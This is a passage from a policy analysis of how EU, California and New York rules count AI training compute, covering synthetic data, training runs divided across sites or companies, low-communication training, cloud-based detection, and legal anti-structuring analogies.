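The guidelines require adding up the training compute of the combined models, which seems the safer rule. If only the largest model counted, a developer could combine any number of models of 9 × 10^24 FLOP without crossing the European threshold. Erben and colleagues add the totals when a developer combines separately trained models for text and images, and they give no convincing reason to treat a mixture of experts differently. The sum may overstate how capable the combined model is. But a provider whose model crosses the threshold can present evidence to the Commission that the model is not among the most advanced, and the Commission can then exempt the provider from the extra duties.

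A developer could also keep the ten models separate and send each question to the most suitable one. Erben and colleagues would not add the models' compute together, because choosing between models does not change their parameters. They doubt that the group would have dangerous abilities that no single model has.

A frozen teacher is a model whose parameters stay fixed while a student model learns from it. Erben and colleagues would count the computation the teacher uses to score the student's training text, but not the computation used to train the teacher. This fits their test poorly, because the teacher's scores for a given text don't depend on what the student has learned so far, and a developer could store them for use with another student. The study's annex lists distillation among the problems that still need attention.

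When two models train against each other, the study would count the training of both because each improves in response to the other. The guidelines exclude the training of auxiliary models and don't distinguish this case.

Erben and colleagues also oppose an exemption for training intended to make a model safer. Such training can improve a model's capabilities as well, and a regulator would struggle to separate the two effects.

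### The disagreement over synthetic data

Recital 111 includes synthetic data generation in the compute to be counted, and the guidelines do the same except where the data is public. Erben and colleagues would leave out the compute used to generate all reusable synthetic data, though they acknowledge that the recital suggests otherwise.

Their main reason is that the compute does not belong to any one model. A developer can store a generated data set and train many models on it, as it can with text written by people. They also expect the compute to be hard to measure. An auditor cannot easily tell whether a data set contains synthetic text or which model produced it. UltraFeedback, a data set used to train models to prefer better answers, drew on 17 models, many of them closed and with undisclosed compute. The compute per useful sample also varies widely, because one developer may keep a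 tenth of the answers it generates and another a hundredth. Finally, they want the rules to treat companies that generate data themselves the same as companies that buy it.

These are good reasons to expect errors in the count, but leaving out the compute used to generate training data can create a much larger error. Generating a token takes about two operations per parameter, while training on it takes about six. If the generating model is as large as the model being trained and the developer keeps one sample in ten, generation takes 20 operations per parameter for each token kept. That is more than three times the compute needed to train on the token once. If the generating model is five times as large, generation takes almost 17 times as much compute as training. A developer that relied heavily on such data could leave most of its compute out of the official total.

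The exclusion also conflicts with the study's advice on measurement. Erben and colleagues warn against excluding particular techniques because hardware records show how much computation a chip performed but not its purpose. If a developer generates data and trains a model on the same chips, an inspector would have trouble telling the two apart.

The guidelines avoid some of these difficulties. Discarded samples cause less trouble when the provider counts all of them, and a company that generates its own data can check its records. But the guidelines also count the compute used to generate private synthetic data, whoever generated it, and a provider that bought the data may be unable to find out how much compute was used.

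### One project under three sets of rules

A hypothetical developer pre-trains a model partly on private synthetic data generated by one of its older models. It then combines the new model with a second, separately trained model in a mixture of experts and applies reinforcement learning to the result. The table shows the computation the developer would count, in units of 10^24 FLOP.

| Computation | Compute used | EU guidelines | JRC study | SB 53 |
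|---|---|---|---|---|
| Main pre-training run | 6 | 6 | 6 | 6 |
| Training the second model | 2 | 2 | 0 | Unclear |
| Generating the synthetic data, including discarded samples | 2 | 2 | 0 | Not mentioned |
| Reinforcement learning, including the model's attempts | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Training the older model that wrote the data | 5 | 0 | 0 | Not mentioned |
| Abandoned experiments | 3 | 0 | 0 | Not mentioned |
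| **Total** | **19** | **11** | **7** | **At least 7** |

Under the guidelines, the total is 1.1 × 10^25 FLOP and the developer must notify the Commission. Under the study's rules, the total is 7 × 10^24 FLOP, which is below the European threshold. Reinforcement learning makes up only a seventh of this lower total, so the developer might not have to track it in detail.

The project is far below California's threshold on any reading. If every item were ten times as large, 7 × 10^25 operations would clearly count under SB 53. Adding the second model and the synthetic data would bring the total to 1.1 × 10^26, but it is unclear from the statute's wording whether the developer has to add them.

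## One training run divided over time, accounts and sites

Adding up a model's training compute requires knowing which computing jobs went into it. A developer can spread those jobs over several months, cloud accounts or data centres and still get much the same model. If a law treated each job as a separate training run, developers could stay below any threshold by making the jobs smaller.

### When several jobs are one run

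Ordinary training already consists of many jobs. Faults caused 419 interruptions in 54 days while Meta trained Llama 3.1 405B, as Avraham, Shevchenko and colleagues note in *Agora* (2026). After each fault, developers restart from the latest checkpoint. If every restart began a new run, Meta's average run would have used about 9 × 10^22 FLOP. That is less than a hundredth of the European threshold, although the whole computation was nearly four times it.

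Developers also split large runs across sites. Google trained Gemini at several, according to Lockwood's *multicluster training*. NVIDIA trained its Nemotron-4 340B model in two data centres about 1,000 kilometres apart, at more than 96% of the speed it achieved in one. Limits on power and cooling are now pushing clusters of more than 100,000 chips beyond a single data centre, as Shilov reports in *Power and cooling limits push 100,000+ accelerator AI clusters* (2026). Using several sites is therefore poor evidence of evasion.

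A better test is whether the jobs contribute to the same weights. Two jobs belong to one run if one starts from weights the other produced, or if they exchange updates while running. This test doesn't depend on dates, account names or addresses, which a developer can easily change.

*Detecting Compute Structuring in AI Governance is Likely Feasible*, by Seferis and Fist (2026), describes three ways to make one run look like something else:

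- **Sequential jobs.** The developer divides the training into stages, and each stage continues from the partly trained weights of the one before. Different accounts or cloud companies may host the stages.
- **Parallel jobs.** Several accounts or companies each host a copy of the model. The copies train on different data at the same time and periodically exchange updates.
- **Masking.** The developer makes a training job resemble other work, such as a scientific simulation or a service that answers users' questions.

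Seferis and Fist consider sequential jobs the easiest and cheapest of these methods, because the training itself hardly changes.

### Ten stages of 10^25 FLOP

Suppose a developer trains a model with 400 billion parameters on about 42 trillion tokens. By the 6ND formula, this takes 10^26 FLOP. The developer divides the data into ten equal parts and trains on one part at a time, using 10^25 FLOP for each. After each part, it saves the weights and moves them to a different cloud company.

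If a developer trained a model in ten stages of exactly 10^25 FLOP each, no stage would come near a limit of 10^26 FLOP applied to each job separately. A law based on cumulative compute adds the stages together, for a total of exactly 10^26. The American laws apply only above that figure, so the model would cross their threshold as soon as the developer began to fine-tune it. It would cross the EU's lower threshold at the start of the second stage.

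California's SB 53 counts a developer's later modifications to an earlier model, so the later stages should count even if the developer argues that each is a new training run. The statute's definition of a frontier developer covers intended as well as past use of compute, so a developer that plans all ten stages and the fine-tuning is covered from the beginning. Whether the statute applies is less clear if a different company carries out each stage.

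A cumulative rule therefore legally covers the divided run, provided that one company is responsible for all of it. A developer that doesn't report the run is breaking the law. The remaining problem is detecting the violation, because the developer knows the total compute but each cloud company sees only a customer that used a tenth of the American threshold.

A threshold for a model's total compute is different from a threshold for reporting a data centre's customers. Hyperdimensional's *Decentralized Training and the Fall of Compute Thresholds*, a newsletter essay written soon after the veto of SB 1047 in 2024, criticises proposals that would have required data centres to verify the identity of customers using very large amounts of compute. In its example, a developer could avoid these checks by using several facilities and staying below the limit at each. The essay concludes that training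 across many sites undermines compute thresholds in general, but its example shows only that a limit applied to each facility fails. A law that counts the model's total compute still applies, though it needs another source of information.

### Training with little communication

Sequential stages are slow if the developer can use only a small cluster for each. Parallel jobs would be faster, but they normally have to exchange large amounts of data.

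When a developer trains a model on many chips, it usually keeps several copies of the model and gives each copy different text. At each training step, the copies exchange gradients, which are lists of numbers showing how each parameter should change. Every copy then applies the average of these gradients, so the copies remain identical. Epoch AI's *How far can decentralized training over the internet scale?* (2025) calculates that each exchange would take about eight days over home internet connections for DeepSeek-V3, a model with 671 billion parameters. The full training run needed about 235,000 exchanges, so it would take about 5,000 years over these connections.

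Low-communication training makes the exchanges much less frequent. The best-known method is DiLoCo, short for "distributed low-communication", which researchers at Google DeepMind introduced in 2023. It works in rounds:

1. Every site starts with the same weights, θ.
2. Each site trains its own copy on its own share of the data for a fixed number of steps, without contacting the others.
3. Each site subtracts its new weights from θ to find how far they have moved.
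4. The sites exchange these differences and average them.
5. Every site applies the average to θ. All the copies are now identical again, and the next round begins.

The update in the last step is:

new θ = θ − α × (average difference)

Here α controls the size of the update. If α is 1, the new weights are the average of the weights at all the sites. In the original experiments, the sites could take up to 500 steps between exchanges with only a small loss in performance, according to Epoch AI. This reduces the data they exchange by a factor of 500.

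The method makes training less efficient because the copies drift apart between exchanges. Two copies may find different good solutions whose average is worse than either. The inefficiency grows with the number of copies. Going from one copy to eight has about the same effect as dividing the training compute by 1.5, and a simple extrapolation suggests that with 10,000 copies the developer would need six times as much compute for the same performance.

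Parallel training over slow connections can make a run harder to detect, but it increases the total compute the developer has to report, which works against staying below a cumulative threshold. A model that needs 8 × 10^25 FLOP at one site would need about 1.2 × 10^26 at eight, which is above the American threshold.

### How large these runs have become

The table shows notable pre-training runs over the internet, with training compute calculated from the 6ND formula.

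| Model | Parameters | Training tokens | Training compute (FLOP) |
|---|---|---|---|
| INTELLECT-1 | 10 billion | 1 trillion | 6 × 10^22 |
| Consilience 40B | 40 billion | 1.2 trillion | 2.9 × 10^23 |
| Covenant-72B | 72 billion | 1.1 trillion | 4.8 × 10^23 |
| Orion-100B | 100 billion | 1.1 billion | 6.6 × 10^20 |
| Pluralis-8B | 8.6 billion | 500 billion | 2.6 × 10^22 |

Covenant-72B (Lidin, Sarfi and colleagues, 2026) is the largest of these by compute. Anyone with suitable hardware could join. At least 70 participants did so during the run, and about 17 contributed to a typical round. Each round, participants trained separately for 30 steps, which took 20 minutes, and then exchanged updates for about 70 seconds, so their chips were computing about 94.5% of the time.

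The participants also compressed their updates by a factor of more than 146. They sent only the largest changes, in a coarse numerical format, and saved the remainder to add to later updates. Because they exchanged updates only once every 30 steps, this cut communication to less than 1/4,000 of what ordinary training would need.

On MMLU, a test of general knowledge, Covenant-72B scored 67.1%, compared with 65.6% for Llama 2 70B, which Meta trained in a conventional data centre on nearly twice as many tokens. Covenant-72B did slightly worse on some other tests. Lidin and colleagues acknowledge that the comparison isn't fully controlled, because the models were trained on different data with different recipes. Llama 2 also dates from 2023, and better data since then could have hidden a loss caused by the low-communication method. The result shows that the method works at this size, but not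 how much efficiency it loses.

Neither of the newer runs used more compute. Orion-100B has more parameters, but its developer stopped training after about two days to save money. Cruz describes it in *Orion-100B* as a test of the system rather than a complete training run. Pluralis-8B trained for 40 days on 330 contributors' machines, most of them with consumer graphics chips, and was 63% as efficient as a conventional cluster. Avraham and colleagues divided the model among the machines, so no contributor held all the weights. The jobs on these machines still formed one run, even though none of them produced a complete model.

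Covenant-72B used about a twentieth of the European threshold of 10^25 FLOP and a two-hundredth of the American threshold of 10^26. Epoch AI estimates that the compute used in such runs has grown about 20-fold a year since 2020. If that growth continued, a run would reach the European threshold about a year after Covenant-72B and the American one in less than two.

Finding enough chips may be harder. The largest project of this kind so far is Folding@home, in which volunteers lent their computers to simulate proteins. At its peak computing power, a 100-day training run would use about 2 × 10^25 FLOP, enough to cross the European threshold but not the American one. Epoch AI thinks much larger training runs over the internet are technically feasible but does not expect them to catch up with the leading developers this decade. A regulator would also easily notice a public project that recruits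 volunteers, but a single developer using the same methods in secret would be harder to detect.

### What cloud records can reveal

Seferis and Fist propose detecting divided runs through cloud companies that rent out chips, which already record much of the necessary information. These companies know which hardware a customer reserved and for how long, and they monitor energy use, the speed of connections between machines, and data entering and leaving the cluster. Some also record how heavily the chips are used.

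The cloud company first sorts individual jobs by comparing each one with three limits: its total number of operations, its operations per second, and the speed of the connections between its machines. It classifies a job as training if the job exceeds all three limits or the customer declares it to be training. It classifies other jobs as "potentially training" if they exceed one or two limits, and as something else if they are below all three.

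Seferis and Fist suggest a limit of 10^24 operations on the total for a single job when the legal threshold is 10^26. About 320 H100 chips running at 40% of their top speed would reach this limit in three months. The limit is a hundred times lower than the legal threshold so that the parts of a divided run show up individually. Each stage in the ten-stage example uses ten times the limit.

For each customer and each period, the method then adds up sequential jobs that could be training. It also adds up parallel jobs if they exchange more than a set amount of data, and then considers combinations of both. The authority inspects the customer if the total reaches the legal threshold, or if the combined speed is high enough to train a leading model in a reasonable time. In the example, the ten stages add up to 10^26 operations and trigger an inspection.

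Masking does not help a developer much at this stage, because it can add misleading activity to a job but can't remove the operations or communication that the training needs. The method is therefore likely to flag disguised training. An inspector might still be unable to identify it as training, because a large service answering users' questions may exceed the same limits.

False alarms could be common. Seferis and Fist would set the speed limit so that training a leading model below it takes at least three to four years. For a model that takes 10^26 operations to train, the limit would be about 10^18 operations a second, or roughly 2,600 H100s running at 40% of their top speed. Epoch AI estimated the world's stock of AI chips in late 2025 as equivalent to 15.7 million H100s, enough for about 6,000 jobs of that size. Seferis and Fist accept some unnecessary inspections because they think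 few companies can afford to train leading models. But their limits would also catch many customers who are using the chips for other work, and the authority would need a quick way to clear them.

### The assumptions behind the method

The method relies on five assumptions: that fewer than ten cloud companies can host the training of a leading model, that they can record the necessary information, that they know who their customers are, that they share reports on large jobs with one another or with a central authority, and that the developer wants to finish within about 18 months.

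The assumption that companies share reports is the furthest from being met. Seferis and Fist say that companies do so only partially, and that a complete system would need cooperation between governments. Without such a system, a customer could place each stage of a training run with a different company, and no one would add up the compute. The reports could use coded identifiers instead of names, but every company would have to give the same customer the same identifier. Even then, the method could miss a project divided among customers that appear unrelated.

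Time limits how far a developer can stretch a run. If chips, algorithms and budgets are all improving, a long run will eventually fall behind a shorter one that starts later. *Does Distributed Training Undermine Compute Governance?*, by Rahman (2026) of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, uses this formula for the longest sensible run, in years:

T = 1 / (g_H + g_S + g_I)

The three terms are the continuous annual growth rates of hardware performance per dollar, algorithmic efficiency and spending on training. At current rates, the result is a training run of about four and a half months, rising to about two years if a treaty slows all three kinds of growth. A developer with reason to wait might still accept a longer run, so records covering only a few months would not be enough. The 18 months that Seferis and Fist assume leaves a reasonable margin under present conditions.

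Seferis and Fist's argument about parallel jobs is weaker. They argue that a training job doesn't normally exchange data with the outside world, so regular exchanges would look suspicious. That is less true now that large developers train across several data centres. They also rely on experiments that cut communication by a factor of 500, and they expect the traffic to remain visible even after a 1,000-fold cut. Covenant-72B has since cut communication more than 4,000-fold. A cloud company may still be able to detect the exchanges, because it knows which customer is responsible and what the chips are doing. But a fixed limit on the amount of data exchanged would need to be lower than Seferis and Fist had reason to expect.

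### Jobs that hardly communicate

Seferis and Fist note that their method fails when parallel jobs exchange almost no data. Researchers have, for example, trained specialised models separately and then combined them into a mixture of experts with a short final stage of training. The jobs don't need to exchange updates until that stage, so the method doesn't add their compute together. The Commission's guidelines would count the compute from all the jobs, so the rule covers this case even though the method doesn't detect it.

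Nobody has shown that this approach can produce a leading model, and Seferis and Fist treat it as a possible future problem. But some other parts of model development already need little communication between machines. According to Epoch AI's *Could decentralized training solve AI's power problem?*, generating synthetic data and reinforcement learning attempts is easier to divide than pre-training. The machines doing this work need a fairly recent copy of the model, and they send back text instead of updates to every parameter.

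More than 800 machines took part in the reinforcement learning of INTELLECT-2, a model from the company Prime Intellect. The machines generating attempts used four times as much compute as those updating the model. To a cloud company, much of this work would look like ordinary use of a finished model. If developers spend more of their compute on reinforcement learning, a larger share of a model's total compute could come from separate jobs.

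An authority could add up all of a customer's large jobs, whether or not they exchange data. That would catch separately trained experts and large amounts of data generation, but it would also cause more false alarms. Seferis and Fist suggest monitoring research on low-communication training and, if necessary, using chips that can produce a trustworthy record of what they have run without revealing the customer's code. They cite an estimate that building this into chips and servers would take two to four years.

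### Privately owned hardware

Cloud records don't help if the developer owns the chips. A very large private data centre is still hard to hide, because outsiders can see the building and measure the power it uses. Rahman therefore studies a developer that owns many small sites, each too small to require registration under the treaty proposed by Scher and colleagues.

Rahman estimates that the hardware for such a run would cost tens of millions of dollars at 10^25 FLOP and billions at 10^26, with a large loss of model quality.

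These figures are extrapolations. Rahman fitted the main efficiency estimates to experiments with at most 16 billion parameters and 16 copies of the model, while the largest cases in the study involve models 10 to 300 times as large and up to 250 times as many copies. Rahman considers it a robust conclusion that developers could cross existing thresholds this way, but sees substantial uncertainty about the exact values above 10^26 FLOP.

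Rahman makes some assumptions that favour the developer: that it can find enough good training data, that every site finishes its work on time, and that it is willing to train for up to two years. Shorter runs would still cross the thresholds, according to Rahman. Other assumptions are pessimistic about the developer's methods, and Covenant-72B did better than several of them. The estimates are therefore more useful for showing how steeply costs rise than for predicting what a particular run would cost.

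Rahman also rates possible countermeasures:

| Countermeasure | Against private groups | Against states | Burden on others | Recommended |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chip registry with location checks | High | Medium | Low | Yes |
| Whistleblower programmes | High | Low | Very low | Yes |
| Registration based on memory | Medium | Medium | Low | Yes |
| Inspections at short notice | Medium | Medium | Low | Yes |
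| Limits on internet speed | High | Low | Extreme | No |
| Monitoring of internet traffic | Very low | Very low | Medium | No |

A chip registry would record who owns each advanced chip and require owners to report transfers. It would be particularly useful against divided runs, which need more chips than a conventional run for the same result. New chips could also help confirm their location by answering signals from known servers, since the delay in the reply limits how far away each chip can be. Many existing chips can't do this, so location checks would be incomplete until those chips wear out or become obsolete.

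Whistleblower programmes could start sooner because they need no new hardware. Every additional site needs people to buy, install and maintain equipment, and any of them might report the project. Rahman bases the proposal on the US Securities and Exchange Commission's programme, which pays informants 10 to 30% of the resulting penalties. The Senate has passed a bill that would apply a similar system to violations of chip export rules, and Rahman would extend that system to unauthorised training runs. Such a programme would do less against a foreign government, whose employees may have no safe way to come forward.

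Registration rules usually apply to clusters above a certain speed. Rahman would also require registration above a certain amount of memory, because memory limits the size of the model a site can hold. Rahman estimates that this would raise the cost of a hidden run of 10^25 FLOP by about half. It would also force the developer to use more sites, which would make tip-offs and inspections more effective. Financial investigators could look for the chip purchases, since spending millions or billions of dollars leaves records.

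### Why both papers can be right

Seferis and Fist conclude that an authority could probably detect a divided run if the developer rents chips from companies that know its identity and can report its activity. Rahman studies a developer that has bought its own chips, with no such company watching it, and finds existing technical measures insufficient.

This also explains their different views of data traffic. An exchange of data may be good evidence for a cloud company, which can connect it to a paying customer and a job that looks like training. The same exchange may be nearly worthless as evidence to an internet provider, which sees encrypted traffic from a connection that could be used for almost anything.

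The methods also support each other. If cloud companies shared their records, a developer determined to hide a run would have to buy chips instead of renting them, which would bring the costs Rahman describes and leave evidence of the purchases. Without shared records, the developer could rent from several companies and avoid most of those costs.

Whether anyone would pay to hide a run depends on what the law requires. Spending billions of dollars to avoid California's transparency reports would make little commercial sense. More companies could afford the tens of millions of dollars needed to hide a run from EU regulators, but selling the resulting model there would give the Commission a reason to ask how it was trained. A treaty that banned such training would create a much stronger motive, especially for a government that did not need to sell the model.

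## One project divided among several companies

A cumulative total easily captures a divided training run when one company is responsible for all of it. When several companies each do part of the work, the law must also specify who the developer is. Suppose a model takes 1.2 × 10^26 operations to train and three companies each perform 4 × 10^25 of them. The model exceeds the American threshold of 10^26 operations, but each company has used only 40% of that amount.

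The European threshold applies to the model regardless of who trained it, and the Commission's guidelines then identify the provider responsible for complying. The California and New York laws also require that a single person has used, or intends to use, that much compute. Dividing the work among companies is therefore a greater problem for the two state laws.

### Subsidiaries of one parent

California's SB 53 requires a developer to add its affiliates' revenue to its own, but it has no similar rule for compute. An affiliate is a person who controls a company, is controlled by it, or is under common control with it. A company must also be a frontier developer before its revenue can make it a large one. Read literally, the law might not apply to any of three subsidiaries that split a training run, however rich their parent is.

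California could reply that the parent is the developer. The definition covers a person who has "initiated the training of" a frontier model, and it does not require that person to own the chips or employ the engineers. A company that rents chips still uses their computing power, so a parent that plans a model, pays for it and assigns the stages to its subsidiaries has arguably used all the compute. The parent could answer that the subsidiaries made their own decisions, but it would then have to explain why three independent teams trained the same weights.

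New York's law is better suited to this case than SB 53, which does not define "person" in its chapter on frontier models. New York State Senate's *An Act to amend the general business law* (2026), which rewrote the RAISE Act, defines the term to include a joint venture and any "group of persons acting in concert". Three subsidiaries following one plan could therefore count as a single person that used 1.2 × 10^26 operations. The act is not yet in force, so no court has tested this reading, and the act does not specify which member of a group would have to file.

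New York's disclosure statement would help show common ownership, because a privately held developer must list its current main owners and those from the previous five years. But subsidiaries that each claim to be below the threshold would not file one.

In the EU, splitting the project among subsidiaries does very little to avoid the compute threshold. If three subsidiaries each use 4 × 10^24 FLOP, the model's total is 1.2 × 10^25, which is above the threshold. The European Commission treats later training on a provider's behalf like the provider's own, so the subsidiary that puts the model on the market would have to count the work its sister companies did for it.

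### Joint ventures

If several companies set up a new company to train the model, that company has used all the compute and is a frontier developer in both states. It had no revenue in the previous year, so whether it is a large frontier developer depends on whether its owners are affiliates. That depends on control, which neither law defines. An owner with 60% of the shares would normally have control, but three owners with a third each might not. The law firm Steptoe suggests in *California is instituting new compliance obligations under the first AI safety act* that affiliates could include major investors.

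If the owners are not affiliates, the venture must publish transparency reports and report serious incidents, but it needs no safety framework. In New York, it would not need a disclosure statement either. The state's main penalty clause covers only large frontier developers, so the attorney general could not use it to fine the venture even for failing to report an incident.

The partners might instead sign a contract and each train part of the model on their own chips. California would then have to argue that one of them used the others' compute. New York could treat the joint venture as the person that trained the model.

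Under the Commission's guidelines, when a consortium or collaborative has a model developed for it and places it on the market, the provider is usually the coordinator but may be the consortium itself, depending on the facts. For an open training run such as Covenant-72B, the provider would probably be the organiser, not the 70 or more participants who lent their hardware. A project without a clear coordinator would be harder to classify.

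### Contractors

A developer can also pay another company to train part of a model and hand over the weights. Suppose a contractor pre-trains a model with 9 × 10^24 FLOP and its customer fine-tunes it with another 2 × 10^24. Under the EU guidelines, the result depends on the relationship between them:

| Relationship | Provider | Result |
|---|---|---|
| The contractor trains the model on the customer's behalf | The customer | The total is 1.1 × 10^25 FLOP, so the customer must notify the Commission |
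| The contractor supplies its own model and the customer modifies it independently | The contractor, for the original model | The original is below 10^25 FLOP and the modification is below one-third of it, so normally neither company must notify |

The companies have an incentive to describe contract work as a sale. The Commission would look at the facts, and its guidelines suggest that control over the weights may be important in deciding who modified a model. If the customer specified the design, supplied the data and received the only copy of the weights, it would be hard to call the contractor an independent supplier.

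The same distinction matters in California at ten times the scale. A customer that commissions the pre-training has a strong claim to have "initiated" it, while one that buys a finished model does not. In New York, the two companies might be acting in concert, but that phrase needs a limit because every customer cooperates with its suppliers. New York could set that limit by regulation. According to Cooley's *New York’s Frontier AI Law Gets a California Makeover*, the state's new AI office has broad power to make rules, and the agency administering California's law was given no similar authority.

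### The ban on splitting cash transactions

American banks must report cash transactions above $10,000. In 1986 Congress made it a crime to split transactions to avoid these reports. Drug traffickers had been converting their cash in small amounts, and several appeals courts did not consider this a crime, according to the Department of Justice's *Structuring*.

The U.S. Code's *Structuring transactions to evade reporting requirement prohibited* bans structuring a transaction "for the purpose of evading" the reporting rules, attempting to do so, or helping someone else do so. The maximum sentence is five years in prison, or ten in aggravated cases.

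The facts of *Ratzlaf v. United States*, a 1994 U.S. Supreme Court case, show how the ban works. Waldemar Ratzlaf owed a casino in Reno $160,000 and came to pay with $100,000 in cash. The casino told him that it would have to report the cash but not a cashier's cheque. It lent him a limousine and an employee to take him to nearby banks, where he bought cheques, each from a different bank and for less than $10,000. Prosecutors charged Ratzlaf, his wife and the employee.

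Ratzlaf admitted that he had meant to avoid the reports. The Court held, by five votes to four, that this was not enough to convict him. The penalty applied only to people who broke the law "willfully", so the government had to prove that he knew structuring was illegal. The majority thought people could have innocent reasons for splitting cash, such as fear that a bank's report would attract burglars. It also gave the example of a business owner who deposits $9,500 twice a week to reduce the risk of a tax audit.

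Congress responded by removing the willfulness requirement. Since September 1994, prosecutors have had to prove only that the defendant acted to evade the reporting rules, according to the Department of Justice's *Sample Instruction*. The business owner in the Court's example would probably now be guilty, because she splits her deposits to keep the bank from reporting them. Someone who split deposits only for fear of burglary would have a better defence.

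A similar ban for AI would not require proof that the companies had a common owner. A contractor that knowingly helped would also be liable. Prosecutors could easily show that a company planning a run of this size knew about the threshold, but they would have more trouble showing that it divided the work to avoid it, since companies often use several suppliers because of chip shortages and limits on power.

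The ban on structuring also fills a gap that is less serious in AI law. The bank, not the customer, has to report transactions, so a customer who keeps each one small violates no reporting duty. An AI developer has to add up its own compute and already breaks the law if it leaves out stages that count. A structuring ban for AI would therefore matter mainly where the law doesn't attribute the other companies' compute to anyone.

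### The rule on avoiding merger review

The Hart-Scott-Rodino Act requires companies to notify the US government before large mergers and wait while it reviews them. Under the Federal Trade Commission's *§ 801.90* (2010), the authorities disregard any transaction or device that companies use to avoid this duty and apply the law to the substance of the deal.

In one of the rule's examples, a company divides the sale of a chain of 20 hardware shops into five contracts of $12 million each and completes them on five successive days. The notification threshold is $50 million, but the rule treats the contracts as one sale for $60 million, which the companies must report. By the same reasoning, the three subsidiaries' work would count as one AI training run of 1.2 × 10^26 operations.

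The authorities have used the rule against arrangements that resemble the joint venture and the contractor. HSF Kramer's *When is a transaction that avoids HSR a transaction for avoidance* (2026) describes how the construction company Beazer bought shares in Koppers in 1987, stopping just below the threshold. Beazer then formed a partnership with two financial institutions to buy more. No partner held 50%, so under the merger rules nobody controlled the partnership, and it did not file. Beazer later acquired the institutions' shares on terms agreed in advance. It paid a $760,000 penalty in 1992.

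In other cases from the 1980s, investors had a bank buy shares that they could later take over. The government argued that the bank was only their agent. Donald Trump was among the investors who settled, and he paid $750,000.

The rule applies only if the companies chose the structure to avoid or delay filing and the underlying deal was one they had to report. Federal Trade Commission staff explain that a buyer who deliberately stops below the threshold breaks no rule, because there is no larger purchase behind the smaller one. A developer that trains a weaker model to stay below a compute threshold is in the same position.

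The staff judge purpose by asking whether the benefit that motivated the structure came from avoiding or delaying the filing. In 2016 Toshiba wanted to be paid for its medical business before its financial year ended, which left no time for a review of the sale to Canon. Canon paid about $6 billion for options and a non-voting share, while a specially created company held the voting shares, which it had bought for $900. Toshiba had a business reason to hurry, but the benefit came from delaying the filing. Canon and Toshiba each paid a $2.5 million penalty.

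This gives a regulator a way to deal with mixed motives. A developer that uses a contractor for its cheap electricity would save money whether or not there was a threshold. But if it divides the work so that it can release a model before completing a safety assessment, the benefit comes from avoiding the duty, even if an early release is also good for business.

The limits of the rule are still in dispute. In December 2025 Nvidia paid $20 billion for a non-exclusive licence to the technology of Groq, another chip company, and hired many of its key employees. Neither a non-exclusive licence nor hiring staff requires a merger filing. HSF Kramer argues that the deal had real economic substance and that Groq remained in business, so the rule should not apply without evidence of subterfuge. In September 2026 the Justice Department was examining whether Nvidia had structured the deal to avoid review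 (Stanciuc 2026, *The Justice Department is investigating whether Nvidia structured its Groq deal*). An AI developer could make a similar arrangement by licensing another company's partly trained model and hiring the team that built it.

### Evidence from a shared training project

These laws rely on three kinds of proof, and an AI project would leave different evidence for each.

| Test | What the authority must prove | Possible evidence |
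|---|---|---|
| Common control | One person can direct the companies | Share registers, board seats, voting agreements |
| Concerted action | The companies followed a shared plan | Contracts, payments, transfers of weights, a common training schedule |
| Purpose | The companies divided the work to avoid the duties | Internal messages, an earlier plan for a single run, added costs with no other benefit |

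Concerted action may be the easiest to prove from technical records. Developers usually make large adjustments to a model's parameters early in training and smaller ones towards the end. A company that stops while the adjustments are still large hands over a model that performs worse than it should, which makes little commercial sense unless another company is about to continue the training. To continue smoothly, the next company also needs the running averages that the training software keeps from earlier steps. Researchers sometimes publish such material, so sharing it would not prove a common plan without other evidence.

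How the companies share financial risk could also help show whether they are dividing one project. HSF Kramer lists signs of avoidance from the merger cases, including an agent with no stake in the assets beyond a fee. A contractor that earns the same fee whether the model succeeds or fails, and keeps no rights to it, looks more like the customer's agent than an independent developer.

### Unconnected companies

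Suppose a company trains a model with 7 × 10^25 operations and publishes the weights. Another company downloads the model, uses 10^25 operations to improve its programming skills, and publishes the result. Three more companies do the same in turn, each starting from the latest version and adding skills its own customers want. The last version has taken a total of 1.1 × 10^26 operations to train, although the companies never communicated with each other.

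A rule that adds up affiliates' compute would not apply, because no one controls all five companies. They also did not act in concert, unless downloading a public file counts as acting in concert with its publisher. A structuring ban would fail because each company wanted a better product and would have done the same work without a threshold. The merger rule would fail for the same reason, and also because the companies did not divide a single deal. At a tenth of the scale, the model would normally go unreported under the EU guidelines too, because each company adds less than a third of the compute already used.

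Companies that did have a plan could imitate this pattern by publishing the weights at every handover. This would give the model to their competitors, which is a lot to give up to avoid transparency duties. The authority would then have to find the agreement between the companies, because the public record would look the same with or without one.

A legislature could avoid these questions of proof by making whoever takes a model over the threshold responsible for it. In the example, that would be the last company, which did about 9% of the training. That company might not know the total compute if earlier companies had not published their figures, and a small company could take on all of a frontier developer's duties by making a minor improvement. California's legislature chose not to burden smaller companies behind the frontier, but it acknowledged in SB 53's opening findings that their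 models may pose significant catastrophic risk in the future and that further legislation may then be necessary.

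## Distillation: training a model on another model's outputs

Distillation trains one model, the student, to imitate the outputs of another, the teacher. It requires only those outputs, whereas a company that continues training another company's model needs its weights. Because the student has its own parameters and only learns from the teacher's outputs, its compute total usually excludes the compute used to train the teacher. How much this weakens a threshold depends on how much of the teacher's ability the student acquires and how much compute the student still needs.

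### Learning from probabilities, answers and reasoning

Hinton, Vinyals and Dean (2015), in *Distilling the Knowledge in a Neural Network*, gave the method its name. They worked with networks that sort inputs into classes, such as images of handwritten digits. Such a network gives each class a score and converts the scores into probabilities:

p_i = exp(z_i / T) / Σ_j exp(z_j / T)

Here z_i is the score for class i, and T is the temperature, which is normally 1. If three classes have scores of 8, 4 and 0, their probabilities are 98.2%, 1.8% and 0.03%. At a temperature of 4 they become 66.5%, 24.5% and 9%, so the probabilities of the unlikely classes are large enough to influence the student's training.

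The small probabilities that a teacher model assigns to wrong answers carry information that a plain label lacks. A network will rarely mistake a BMW for a garbage truck, but it is far less likely to mistake it for a carrot. A student model that learns both probabilities learns something about how the teacher generalises.

In an experiment by Hinton and his co-authors, a large network made 67 errors on a standard test of handwritten digits and a smaller network made 146. Training the smaller network to also match the large one's probabilities cut its errors to 74. The researchers then repeated this training without any examples of the digit 3. The smaller network still recognised 98.6% of the 3s in the test after they corrected its bias against answering "3", though they chose the size of the correction using the test itself, which somewhat inflates the result. The network had learned what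 a 3 looks like from the probabilities the large network assigned to "3" for other digits.

A language model works in the same way, with every possible next token as a class. The teacher can pass on three kinds of material:

| What the student learns from | Access the developer needs |
|---|---|
| The teacher's probability for every possible next token | The teacher's weights, or an owner who supplies the scores |
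| The teacher's answers | Ordinary use of the model |
| The teacher's written reasoning | Ordinary use, if the service displays the reasoning |

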